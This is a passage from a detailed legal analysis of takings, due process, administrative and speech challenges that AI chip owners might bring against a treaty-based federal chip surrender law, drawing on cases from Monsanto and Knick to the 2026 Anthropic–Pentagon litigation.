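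The last condition is that the owner can sue for compensation. The Tucker Act normally satisfies it, but careless drafting could put that in doubt. Monsanto argued that Congress had closed off Tucker Act suits by making owners "forfeit the right to compensation" if they stayed out of arbitration. The justices disagreed because FIFRA did not mention the Tucker Act, which left the remedy in place under the test from the railroad case. The argument was even weaker for public disclosure, where FIFRA had no payment procedure that could have replaced the Tucker Act.

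Congress can therefore use fairly restrictive language about a compensation scheme without barring suits in the Court of Federal Claims. But the Supreme Court had to settle that question for FIFRA, and the injunction remained in force in the meantime. One sentence in a chip law expressly preserving Tucker Act suits would remove the argument that the law bars them.

### Arbitration first, then a lawsuit

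Blackmun read the forfeiture clause as an exhaustion requirement, meaning an owner must complete the statute's own procedure before suing. He explained in a footnote that nobody knows how much the government has taken until that procedure is over. If the EPA's use of some data reduced its value by $10 million and an arbitrator awarded $7 million, the owner's claim against the government would be for the remaining $3 million. If the arbitrator awarded the full amount, the owner would have no claim.

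An owner who boycotted the arbitration would probably lose both remedies. The forfeiture clause would end the claim against the competitor, and the owner would not have taken the step required before suing the government. No such owner was before the Court, so the justices did not have to decide whether this would be fair.

The Tucker Act suit also protected the arbitration scheme from an early challenge. Monsanto claimed that arbitration was unconstitutional, partly because arbitrators had no standards to follow. The justices declined to decide the claim because no arbitrator had yet valued Monsanto's data and the company's right to just compensation did not depend on arbitration alone. Chip owners would likewise have trouble stopping the surrender by challenging a price schedule that had not yet been applied to them. They could accept the scheduled payment and sue for more.

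Owners are at a disadvantage because they may have to go through two proceedings. Stauffer Chemical, one of the firms in the New York case, spent many months in an arbitration that produced 2,700 pages of transcript, and claimed that the award was about $50 million too low. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Union Carbide* that firms could still bring Tucker Act claims for any shortfall on trade secrets submitted between 1972 and 1978. They would have had to present much of the evidence again to another tribunal.

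### Can Congress keep the price dispute away from judges?

Article III of the Constitution gives the judicial power of the United States to judges who have life tenure and whose pay Congress cannot cut. Arbitrators have neither protection. The firms in the New York case argued that Congress had unlawfully given arbitrators the work of judges, and the district court agreed.

In 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed, although four justices did not join O'Connor's majority opinion. She relied on several features of the pesticide law. The right to payment from a competitor came from FIFRA and did not replace a right under state law. It was part of a public health program that companies joined voluntarily. The scheme needed little enforcement by the courts, because the penalties were losing a registration or the right to payment. Courts could still correct fraud and constitutional errors.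 O'Connor called arbitration a "pragmatic solution" to the problem of sharing research costs, and left open whether the lack of standards for arbitrators was a separate defect.

That pragmatism has looked less secure since *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judges to impose civil penalties for securities fraud, because defendants were entitled to a jury in a federal court. The government had relied on the "public rights" exception, which lets Congress send some disputes to other tribunals. The majority said the exception covered matters that the executive and legislative branches could historically have decided by themselves, such as tax collection, immigration and public benefits. It added that "practical" considerations alone had never justified extending the exception to traditional common-law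 suits.

*Jarkesy* did not overrule *Union Carbide*. The majority cited it only to illustrate how confusing the area is. Showalter (2026), in *Defining The Public-Rights Exception After Jarkesy*, writes that nobody knows where the exception's boundaries lie. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026), some appeals courts ask whether a law merely repackages an old common-law claim, while others look for a long history of deciding such disputes outside the courts. The pesticide arbitration would probably pass the first test, because the right to payment was new in 1972, but it would have more difficulty with the second. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear another case, *Sun Valley*, that may clarify the matter.

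A board that set payments for surrendered chips would be easier to defend in court than the pesticide arbitrators in one important respect, because the government would pay the whole amount. Under FIFRA, one private company pays another, and the government is liable only for a shortfall. Congress once decided claims for payment from the government, so these claims fit the historical description of public rights fairly well. Judges of the Court of Federal Claims serve 15-year terms, so a ruling that only life-tenured judges could hear such claims would threaten the Tucker Act system itself.

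But O'Connor's point about voluntary participation would not help, because chip owners would have no choice. This is a good reason not to make the board's decision final. If an owner can take the claim to the Court of Federal Claims and then appeal to the Federal Circuit, whose judges do have life tenure, the board has much less power for a court to object to.

*Jarkesy* is a more direct threat to fines. If an agency could fine owners for hiding chips, the owners would have a serious argument that they were entitled to a jury trial. The Congressional Research Service points to a possible solution in *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), which appears to let an agency investigate and make a preliminary finding only if the government must prove its case to a jury before collecting the fine.

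The New York injunction also shows that a defect in one part of a law can lead a court to block other parts. The only fault the district judge found was the limit on judicial review of the arbitrators' awards, yet he stopped the EPA from using the data at all. The Justice Department argued that the court should have struck out only that limit, especially since FIFRA said that one invalid provision should not affect the others. The Supreme Court never had to decide whether the injunction went too far, but it observed in *Union Carbide* that Congress had tied the EPA's power to issue the competing registrations to the owner's ability to get paid. A ruling against the arbitration could therefore have supported an order blocking the registrations.

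Owners could bring that kind of challenge early. A complaint that a tribunal pays too little has to wait for an award, but the justices let the firms challenge the arbitrators' authority sooner because the firms were certain to come before them. Congress could limit the effect of a successful challenge by providing that, if a court strikes down the claims board, owners must still surrender their chips and can seek compensation directly in the Court of Federal Claims.

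### Chips are not secrets

A trade secret is unusually hard to compensate for after the fact. Its value depends on competitors not having it, disclosure permanently ends the property right, and the owner cannot buy a replacement. The justices still held that a later suit for money was an adequate remedy. Chips such as H100s are interchangeable and have market prices, so by that comparison, an owner who wants an injunction to keep a cluster has a weaker case than Monsanto did.

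The comparison is less favorable to the government if the surrender law also bans private clusters, because the owner could not lawfully use the compensation to buy a replacement. Monsanto, by contrast, could still use its own data to develop products after competitors gained access to it. The Court did not address a law that both takes an asset and bans buying a substitute. A later section considers whether money is adequate in that situation.

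Monitoring could also expose real trade secrets. Inspectors at a data center may learn about a company's training methods or software, and under the treaty some inspectors could be foreign. If the surrender law promised to keep that information confidential and officials then released it, the owner could make much the same claim as Monsanto did for its data from 1972 to 1978. Leaving out the promise would not necessarily protect the government, because the owners would not be disclosing the information voluntarily. FIFRA forbids the EPA to give pesticide data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the data owner's consent, and chip owners would probably ask Congress for something similar.

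## When is a suit for money an inadequate remedy?

The right to sue for compensation defeats a request for an injunction only if the suit is an adequate remedy. The Supreme Court found such a suit adequate for the taking of entire railroads in 1974 and for the taking of trade secrets in *Monsanto*. In a few other takings cases, judges have blocked the government's demand or let the owner seek an order blocking it. Most of those cases involved state laws, compulsory payments, or recurring demands, so they would do little to help an owner facing a single handover of chips under a federal law. An owner facing repeated demands would have a better argument.

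### An immediate violation, but no injunction

Rose Mary Knick owned 90 acres near Scranton, Pennsylvania, including a small graveyard where her neighbors' ancestors were allegedly buried. In 2012 her township ordered all cemeteries to stay open to the public during daylight. A federal court dismissed her takings claim because *Williamson County* (1985) required owners to seek compensation in state court before claiming that a local government had violated the Takings Clause.

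In *Knick v. Township of Scott, Pennsylvania* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled that precedent, five to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a government violates the clause as soon as it takes property without paying, even if the owner can sue later. But he repeatedly said that this does not let a judge stop the taking. As long as owners can sue for compensation, he wrote, "injunctive relief will be foreclosed". Likewise, courts will not use the Administrative Procedure Act to set aside a federal agency's otherwise lawful taking if the owner can get "complete relief" through the Tucker Act.

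Roberts based this on history. Until the 1870s, an owner usually could not sue for the full value of land the government had taken. The owner could sue the responsible official for trespass. If the law provided no compensation, the owner could get damages for the past trespass and an order removing the government from the land. State courts stopped granting such orders once they allowed suits for compensation, and in 1887 the Tucker Act opened the federal courts to similar suits. If owners lost the right to sue for money, courts would presumably grant removal orders again.

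The four dissenters in *Knick* thought that a government with a reliable procedure for paying owners did not violate the Takings Clause, which would leave even less reason for an injunction. The decision strengthened the government's position on injunctions, although an owner can still argue that a particular suit would not provide complete relief.

### The argument for blocking an unpaid taking

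Some scholars have argued that owners should not have to wait. One of their arguments came up in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2013), after the government fined the Hornes, who were raisin handlers, for failing to turn over part of a crop. Five law professors, including Joshua Hawley, now a U.S. senator, filed a brief supporting the Hornes under the name Constitutional Law Scholars.

The professors accepted that an adequate suit for money rules out an injunction, but they denied that the Tucker Act always provides an adequate suit. They wrote that the Supreme Court for decades allowed Tucker Act suits only when the government acknowledged that it was taking property, then abandoned that limit in 1946 without discussing it. They argued that when a law burdens property, does not provide for payment and would be defeated if the government had to pay, courts should conclude that Congress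 withdrew the Tucker Act remedy, because Congress might never have passed the law if it had known the price. Owners could then ask for an injunction.

The professors' argument is hard to reconcile with the railroad case and *Preseault*, in which a law's silence about the Tucker Act left the remedy in place. The Court did not adopt it in *Horne*. It let the family raise the Takings Clause against the fine because the raisin law had displaced the Tucker Act. The Hornes had gone further and argued that owners could generally block a taking even if they could sue for money afterward. Echeverria (2013), in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, called that argument "audacious" and noted that the Court had left it undecided. Six years later, the Court rejected it as a general rule in *Knick*.

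Thomas Merrill, a law professor, made a more limited proposal. According to the online law journal Jotwell, he divided the Supreme Court's decisions into an "A line", which sends owners to the court that awards compensation, and a "B line", which allows other remedies. He wanted courts to use the B line more freely, especially to declare whether a taking had occurred. *Eschewing Anticipatory Remedies for Takings* (2015), a published reply, argued that the two lines do not conflict, because nearly all the B-line cases involve a taking without a public use or an owner who cannot get compensation. *Knick* is more consistent with the reply than with Merrill's proposal.

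Justice Clarence Thomas went further than his colleagues in a separate opinion in *Knick*, calling the government's position a "sue me" approach and writing that the government must pay before or at the time of a taking. If a majority agreed, the government would have to pay owners by the day it collected their chips under a surrender law. But Thomas acknowledged that courts do not grant injunctions when money is adequate, and he doubted that an owner who won should be able to stop an entire program.

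The professors' other argument could cause the government more trouble in practice. They thought an owner could refuse to hand over the property, wait for a fine, and then raise the Takings Clause as a defense. Because the owner would not be asking for an injunction, a court would not have to consider whether money was adequate. *Knick* supports this argument by treating an unpaid taking as an immediate violation. But canceling the fine would come close to invalidating the taking, and Roberts said courts would not invalidate a taking if the Tucker Act provided complete relief. If a surrender law relied only on fines, owners who tried this defense could keep their chips while the case continued. Congress could avoid that by also authorizing officials to collect the chips.

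### Laws that order payments of money

The Coal Act of 1992 made former coal companies pay yearly premiums into a privately run health fund for retired miners. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), four justices concluded that a company could ask a district court to block the premiums as a taking. They thought Congress could not have intended to make the company pay and then sue for a refund, which would be "utterly pointless" because the Treasury would owe it a dollar for every dollar it had paid.

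Those four justices did not speak for a majority. Justice Anthony Kennedy gave them a fifth vote to strike down the law as applied to the company, but he relied on due process and, like the four dissenters, did not think the premiums were a taking. The plurality's reasoning also depended on the difference between money and physical property. A government that collects chips gains control of the hardware and pays the owner its value in cash, so the two transfers do not cancel out.

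A single surrender would therefore fall outside the *Eastern Enterprises* exception. But the exception could apply if the law made owners pay to move their clusters, store them or host inspectors, especially if they had to pay every year. Congress could put such charges in a separate section, so that an order blocking a fee did not also block the handover. A company that the fees would bankrupt would have no stronger claim to the exception, because the four justices based their view of jurisdiction on the pointless exchange of money, not on the size of the company's loss.

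The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, kept the exception narrow in *Purgatory Recreation I, LLC v. United States*, decided in October 2025. The company complained that the government had deprived it of its water rights by cutting off its access across federal land. It asked for a declaration that a complete ban on using those rights would be a taking. The court held that the company first had to seek compensation under the Tucker Act. It wrote that the company knew of no case in which an owner's reliance on the property's economic potential made money an inadequate remedy for "a one-time taking of physical property."

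An AI developer would probably make the same argument about its chips, so this decision is one of the most useful recent precedents for the government. A blog post, *CA10 Can't Use Declaratory Judgment Before Seeking Tucker Act Compensation* (2025), criticized the judges for treating a declaration like an injunction and pointed out that the owner will have no reason to return for a declaration once the Court of Federal Claims has ruled on compensation. That is a fair objection to calling the claim premature, but it does not show that the company would go unpaid.

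### Capped compensation

In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people who lived near planned nuclear reactors challenged a law that limited total liability for an accident to $560 million. They feared the money would run out before all the victims were fully paid. The Supreme Court heard the case even though no accident had happened. It explained in a footnote that a declaration could settle whether the law was constitutional before people suffered "potentially uncompensable damages".

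The Court then upheld the limit and noted that the law had not withdrawn the Tucker Act remedy for any taking. Owners could cite *Duke Power* to get an early hearing on a chip law with a low price schedule or a cap on total payments, but they would probably lose for the same reason.

If the statute caps what each owner can receive, a company that surrenders more than one cluster could reach the cap and receive statutory compensation for the first but not the next. It could still sue for the value of the later cluster.

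### Repeated takings

A 2020 Minnesota law required insulin manufacturers to supply some patients for free. Eligible patients could get 90-day supplies for up to a year, and people with an urgent need could get a 30-day supply. A manufacturer that refused faced penalties of $200,000 a month, rising to $600,000 after a year. The industry's trade group, Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), asked a federal court to stop the program. The trial judge dismissed the case because the companies could sue for compensation in state court.

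The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, revived the lawsuit in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Williams* (2023). The judges found a suit for compensation inadequate because it could pay only for insulin the state had already taken, so the companies would have to keep suing for as long as the program lasted. They distinguished *Hurley* and the railroad case because a single suit could have compensated those owners. They decided only that PhRMA could ask for an injunction, and did not grant one.

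Minnesota's officials asked the full court to reconsider, arguing in *Appellees' Petition for En Banc Rehearing* (2023) that Supreme Court precedent rules out injunctions against takings if the owner can be compensated, and that the decision conflicted with another appeals court's. The state legislature then changed the program to pay manufacturers up to $35 for each 30-day supply, but also to charge them $100,000 a year, according to PhRMA's *Amended Complaint* (2024). *Defendants' Memorandum Supporting Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2024) argued that PhRMA was relying on a harm that no longer existed. In June 2025, the judge let the case continue because PhRMA had plausibly argued that the new fee could be unconstitutional, according to Law360's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Williams et al*.

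Congress might want the AI industry to pay for a chip surrender program, but charging a similar fee to the companies that surrender chips would let them argue that the government was taking back their compensation.

The Eighth Circuit's reasoning does not help an owner who gives up one cluster on one date, even if the loss would ruin the company. It could help an owner who faced a series of orders. The draft treaty could lead to such a series, because the size threshold could fall, officials could collect chips the owner bought later, and inspectors could order a monitored data center to shut down more than once. Still, a few large surrenders over several years would be much easier to litigate than thousands of small insulin claims.

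Continuous monitoring is closer to the insulin program, but a court might treat it as a single taking. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), military planes repeatedly flew low over a chicken farm. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken an easement, meaning a right to use someone else's property, so the farmer did not need a new suit for every flight. A judge could likewise price the right to inspect a data center for as long as the treaty lasted. Congress could further weaken the owner's argument by letting owners add later surrenders to an existing claim.

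### State laws and federal laws

The insulin case involved a state law, and the Tucker Act covers only claims against the United States. When a company challenges a state law, a federal judge must look at the means of payment that state provides. In *DeVillier v. Texas* (2024), the Supreme Court declined to settle whether owners can sue a state for compensation directly under the Takings Clause. *Takings and Implied Causes of Action* (Woolhandler, 2024) describes that choice as "wait and see".

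About six weeks before it decided *Purgatory*, the Tenth Circuit let Teva continue its suit for an injunction against Colorado officials in *Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc. v. Weiser* (2025). Colorado had capped at $60 what pharmacies could charge some uninsured patients for a two-pack of allergy injectors. Teva, which sold the injectors for about $300, had to refund the pharmacy's cost or replace the product. The decision is not binding precedent, and it dealt only with the officials' immunity from suit. The trial judge had already refused a preliminary injunction but left open a later one if money proved inadequate.

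Tobacco companies won an injunction in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required them to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists under certain conditions. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, upheld an order blocking the law as an unconstitutional taking of trade secrets. The law offered the companies no payment. Monsanto's secrets were at least as valuable to it, but Monsanto could sue the federal government for their value under the Tucker Act. A chip law would not be blocked for lack of compensation unless Congress barred owners from suing in the Court of Federal Claims.

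Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has already tried a takings challenge. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued to block enforcement, arguing that the law violated the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains. Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction on March 4, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

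The takings claim failed at that stage because xAI described its secrets too abstractly, PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's objection to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief on July 22 defending the need for transparency, according to the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

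A chip owner would not have xAI's problem of proof, because a cluster has serial numbers and a purchase price and is clearly property.

### A federal case that went the other way

The owners' best federal example comes from copyright law, which requires publishers to deposit two copies of each work for the Library of Congress. In June 2018, the Copyright Office demanded one copy each of 341 books from Valancourt, a small publisher of rare and out-of-print titles. The Office cut the list to 240 in August. Valancourt could be fined up to $250 a book for refusing, plus $2,500 if the refusal was willful or repeated.

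The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2023 that the demand was an uncompensated taking. It sent the case back for a judgment in Valancourt's favor and an award of relief, according to Justia's *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Merrick Garland* (2023). The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) told the Speaker of the House that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

In 2026 a district judge declared that the August 2018 demand violated the Takings Clause and ordered the Copyright Office not to enforce it, as Copyhype (2026) reports. The judge refused to forbid hypothetical future demands, according to Law360's *Judge Blocks Enforcement Of Copyright Deposit Copy Requirement In Lawsuit* (2026).

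Chip owners would have good reason to sue in Washington and cite *Valancourt*, because the courts blocked a federal demand for physical goods instead of leaving the publisher to sue for their price. But the order covers only one demand letter. The deposit law also threatened the publisher with fines and offered no payment for the books, while a surrender law could promise to pay for every chip. That promise may not be necessary under *Preseault*, but it would make *Valancourt* much easier to distinguish.

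The decision could be more useful to an owner who received several demands. The judge's refusal to block future letters suggests the owner would have to challenge each order as it arrived, or show that the next one was certain. If the government listed all its demands in a single schedule, that certainty would be easier to prove, but it would also be easier to compensate the owner in one suit.

### An owner whose business would not survive

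A company might argue that it will close if it loses its chips. Outside takings law, that argument can be powerful. In *Doran v. Salem Inn* (1975), the Supreme Court recognized that a threat of bankruptcy can justify a preliminary injunction, because a later win might be useless to a business that has already closed.

The takings cases are less favorable to owners. Neither Kincaid nor Monsanto could stop the government, and the *Purgatory* judges rejected the idea that a property's value could be so large and hard to measure that money was inadequate. An owner might answer that just compensation often leaves out lost business, so a suit for money would not cover the real harm. The government would reply that the Takings Clause requires payment for the property, and that a loss the clause doesn't cover is no reason to block the taking. Under current law, the government would probably win that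 argument.

The argument is somewhat stronger if the law also bans private clusters, which keeps the company from buying replacements. But the Supreme Court has never made an injunction depend on whether the owner could replace the property, and the Preseaults could not have bought another strip of land in the same place. If the ban was severe enough to count as a taking, the company could seek compensation for that too. A judge who wanted to help the company would have to decide that the ban made the loss "potentially uncompensable" as the *Duke Power* footnote uses the phrase, which would extend a remark about a capped accident fund far beyond its context.

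The company has a better argument about delay. A startup that borrowed money to buy its chips may have to keep repaying the loan while its claim waits in the Court of Federal Claims. Interest would increase the eventual award, but it would not help the startup pay wages in the meantime. Brennan thought interest was enough for the railroads' creditors, but a judge might find that reasoning less convincing for a solvent company, and might briefly pause the surrender while considering the question. An advance payment large enough to cover the company's debts on the chips would make the claim much less urgent.

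The government's position would be weakest if repeated actions against a company threatened to ruin it. Suppose officials took the company's main cluster, then its replacement chips, and then ordered its last monitored servers to shut down, without paying anything in between. The company could rely on the Eighth Circuit's reasoning about repeated suits and show that it would not survive long enough to bring them. Even then, the court would have to extend a decision about a state insulin program to a federal law backed by the Tucker Act.

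## Which legal challenges does paying owners not answer?

A compensation clause removes only the objection that owners will not be paid. Owners can still argue that the government has no right to the chips, or that officials are collecting them unlawfully. The rule from the railroad case, *Monsanto* and *Knick* does not defeat those arguments, because it protects only takings that are otherwise lawful.

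### No authority to take the property

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). On April 8, 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected seizure as a way to settle labor disputes. The companies' managers kept running the mills under government direction.

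A district judge issued a preliminary injunction on April 30, and an appeals court suspended it the same day. The Supreme Court heard argument on May 12 and ruled for the companies, six to three, on June 2, 55 days after the seizure. The government had argued that the companies could recover any losses in the Court of Claims. Justice Hugo Black answered that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover there for property that officials had taken unlawfully (see the next section). He also thought the losses would be hard to measure.

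Justice Douglas, who later dissented in the railroad case, reasoned in a separate opinion that only Congress can authorize a taking because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it.

A treaty might not give the president authority to collect chips without a statute. Chief Justice Fred Vinson cited the country's treaty commitments in his *Youngstown* dissent but did not persuade the majority. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president could not turn a treaty obligation into binding domestic law on his own authority if the treaty itself did not do so. If the Senate approved a chip treaty but Congress had not yet passed a surrender law, a presidential order to collect chips would look much like Truman's order to seize the steel mills.

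Judges disagreed about how the government's authority relates to compensation in a dispute over a ranch in Honduras. Temistocles Ramirez, an American citizen, and his companies had invested about $13 million in the ranch and a meat and shrimp packing business there. In 1983 the Defense Department chose the ranch for a camp to train Salvadoran soldiers. Ramirez alleged that the camp spread over about 90 percent of the year-round grazing land, that stray bullets killed cattle, and that nobody paid him. He asked for an injunction and carefully avoided the word "taking".

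In *Ramirez de Arellano v. Weinberger* (1983), Judge Antonin Scalia wrote for a D.C. Circuit panel that Ramirez could not avoid the Tucker Act by leaving out a "talismanic word". The panel refused the injunction partly because he could sue for money, and partly because the order would interfere with foreign affairs and require a court to supervise a military camp abroad. Judge Malcolm Wilkey argued in dissent that the Tucker Act did not cover acts beyond an official's authority, so an injunction was the American owners' only remedy against the government. Scalia replied that an official can break the law while carrying out his normal duties, and that owners can usually still recover unless Congress meant to forbid the taking or exclude liability.

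In October 1984 the full court reversed the panel and let Ramirez seek an injunction, with Wilkey now writing for the majority. The Supreme Court vacated that decision in 1985 and told the lower court to reconsider it in light of new legislation and later events. Neither the panel's opinion nor the full court's is binding today, but the case suggests that chip owners would argue in their complaint that officials had no authority, and would not mention compensation.

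### What a clear statute would change

An act of Congress ordering the surrender would defeat most of the *Youngstown* argument. Justice Robert Jackson's influential concurrence in that case said presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action. Owners would then have to argue that officials went beyond what the statute permits in order to meet the treaty's requirements.

The statute could easily cover fewer chips than the treaty does. If Congress defined covered clusters only by computing capacity, a lab with ten H200s would fall below the statutory threshold but above the treaty's memory limit. Officials who collected those chips would comply with the treaty but exceed their authority under the statute, and the lab would have a good case for an injunction.

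Later decisions by the treaty's bodies raise a similar problem. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit held that decisions the parties to the Montreal Protocol made after ratification were not law that American courts could enforce. A chip law could avoid some of this uncertainty by having an American official adopt each change under limits Congress had already set.

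The government might instead use an existing statute, most likely the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that it lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on terms he considers necessary. Chips are materials, and the government would be demanding a product that already exists. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and locking up or destroying equipment may not count as allocating it. Rozenshtein also points to the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorization from Congress before accepting a claim to vast power. The Supreme Court had recently relied on it to strike down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The act was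 also due to expire in September 2026 unless Congress extended it again.

### Public use

A taking for a purely private purpose is unlawful even if the government pays the owner, but a law meant to reduce the danger from AI should easily pass the lenient test in *Monsanto*.

An owner would have a stronger case if officials took chips from one company and gave them to its competitor. Even that transfer might be lawful if the competitor ran a monitored facility under the treaty, because private companies may carry out a public purpose. The owner would have to show that the public purpose was a pretext for helping the competitor.

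### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The other main claims all came up in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic sued the Pentagon. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted permission for "all lawful uses". On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

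Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon then issued two formal designations. Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that they rested on different statutes. The company challenged one in a federal district court in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit, and got opposite results.

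In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction 27 days after the announcements, on March 26. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a hearing, and violated the statute behind the designation. On September 25, two of the three D.C. Circuit judges in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other designation.

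On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

The Anthropic rulings show how judges treat an AI company's objections other than a takings claim when the government says national security is at stake. Neither court decided a takings claim, and the government did not seize any of Anthropic's hardware.

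Anthropic argued under *Youngstown* that the president had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected this argument because the company had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing, and because a claim that the president exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Anthropic did succeed in arguing that the agencies had broken the laws governing their own conduct. If Congress passed a surrender law and officials went beyond it, chip owners would probably do better with that kind of claim than with *Youngstown*.

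### No hearing before the seizure

The Fifth Amendment also bars the government from taking property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to object beforehand. A court weighs the owner's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of additional safeguards, and the government's reasons for moving quickly.

Owners cannot demand an individual hearing on whether Congress should have passed the law, but they could ask for one on facts about their own property, such as whether two rooms of servers count as a single cluster. In the railroad case, Brennan answered that owners assured of fair value with interest could ask for nothing more. That does not fully settle the matter, because he was discussing a dispute over price, and an owner whose cluster is below the threshold should not have to surrender it at any price.

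The government's best argument for seizing chips before a hearing would be that they are easy to move. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed officials to seize a yacht without a prior hearing, partly because the owner could have moved, hidden or destroyed it. That reasoning would apply better to an unregistered cluster of 20 chips than to a large data center whose chips inspectors had already counted.

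The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that in a real emergency the government can act first and hold a hearing later, as when it freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. But the court found that the Pentagon had not shown an emergency. Judge Lin thought an earlier hearing would have mattered. Officials feared that Anthropic could shut off or alter Claude during a military operation, and she thought the company could easily have explained that it had no access to models once the Pentagon had deployed them.

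The D.C. Circuit rejected the same type of claim under the other statute, which lets the Pentagon delay notice when national security urgently requires it. For the majority, it was enough that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and then given it a fair chance to respond.

A chip law could meet the stricter standard fairly easily. Lin wrote that when there is no emergency, the government must give notice, disclose the unclassified material it relies on, and allow at least a written reply. Officials could do all three in the weeks between the inventory and the move.

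A chip owner who could recover the value of a cluster would also have a weaker claim to an emergency order, even one based on due process. In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. In the order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges called Anthropic's interests "primarily financial" but still considered the harm irreparable, because the company had no way to recover its losses if it won. Lin disagreed about the nature of the harm, and treated the constitutional violations themselves as injuries that money could not repair.

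### Arbitrary orders

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's final decision if the agency exceeded its statutory authority, skipped a required procedure or acted arbitrarily. An agency acts arbitrarily if, for example, it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Paying owners for their chips does not correct these errors, so an owner can still have the decision set aside.

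The Pentagon's evidence against Anthropic was thin. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo that an official wrote one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The statute allowed a designation only if less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and Lin found no evidence that the Pentagon had considered any. The day after the designation became final, the same official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

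The wording of the two statutes may also have affected the outcomes. The statute before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, while the statute before the D.C. Circuit refers to "any person". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, still concluded that the statute there did not authorize the Pentagon's action.

If the statute covered every cluster of more than 16 chips, a company with 5,000 H100s would have difficulty arguing that an order it received was arbitrary. Owners would have a better chance of challenging decisions that required judgment, such as which data centers were secure enough to stay where they were. The agency should record its reasons for those decisions before it issues the orders.

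Even a successful challenge might not stop the handover. Judges can send a flawed decision back to the agency for correction and leave it in force in the meantime. They consider how serious the error is and how much disruption setting the decision aside would cause, so an imminent treaty breach would be a strong argument for leaving it in force. Lin refused to leave the Pentagon's decision in force because its errors were serious and the Pentagon had shown no harm during five months under the preliminary injunction.

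Congress can also choose which court hears challenges. The statute in the D.C. Circuit case sends them straight to that court and bars review elsewhere. Even on an expedited schedule, the judges took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case, and the designation stayed in force throughout. A chip law with a similar provision could keep collection going during the appeals and prevent conflicting orders from district judges. The government also suggested that the statute barred the D.C. Circuit from suspending the designation, but the judges did not need to decide whether it did.

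### Speech

For a retaliation claim, the owner must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something seriously harmful to it, and that the speech was the reason. Both courts thought Anthropic had met the first two requirements, but they disagreed about the third.

Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit's explanation of the designation. Anthropic argued publicly for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025, and during that period the Pentagon gave it a share of a $200 million contract. Negotiations continued after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only after the company refused the contract term. Lin considered the same events but gave more weight to officials' statements, including their complaints about the company's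 "arrogance" and its hostility in the press.

If a surrender law applied to everyone above a fixed threshold, an owner that had criticized the treaty could hardly claim that Congress had singled it out. But a claim of retaliation would be plausible if officials moved that owner's cluster first, or refused to let its data center stay in place after approving similar ones. Paying full value for the hardware would not make the retaliation lawful.

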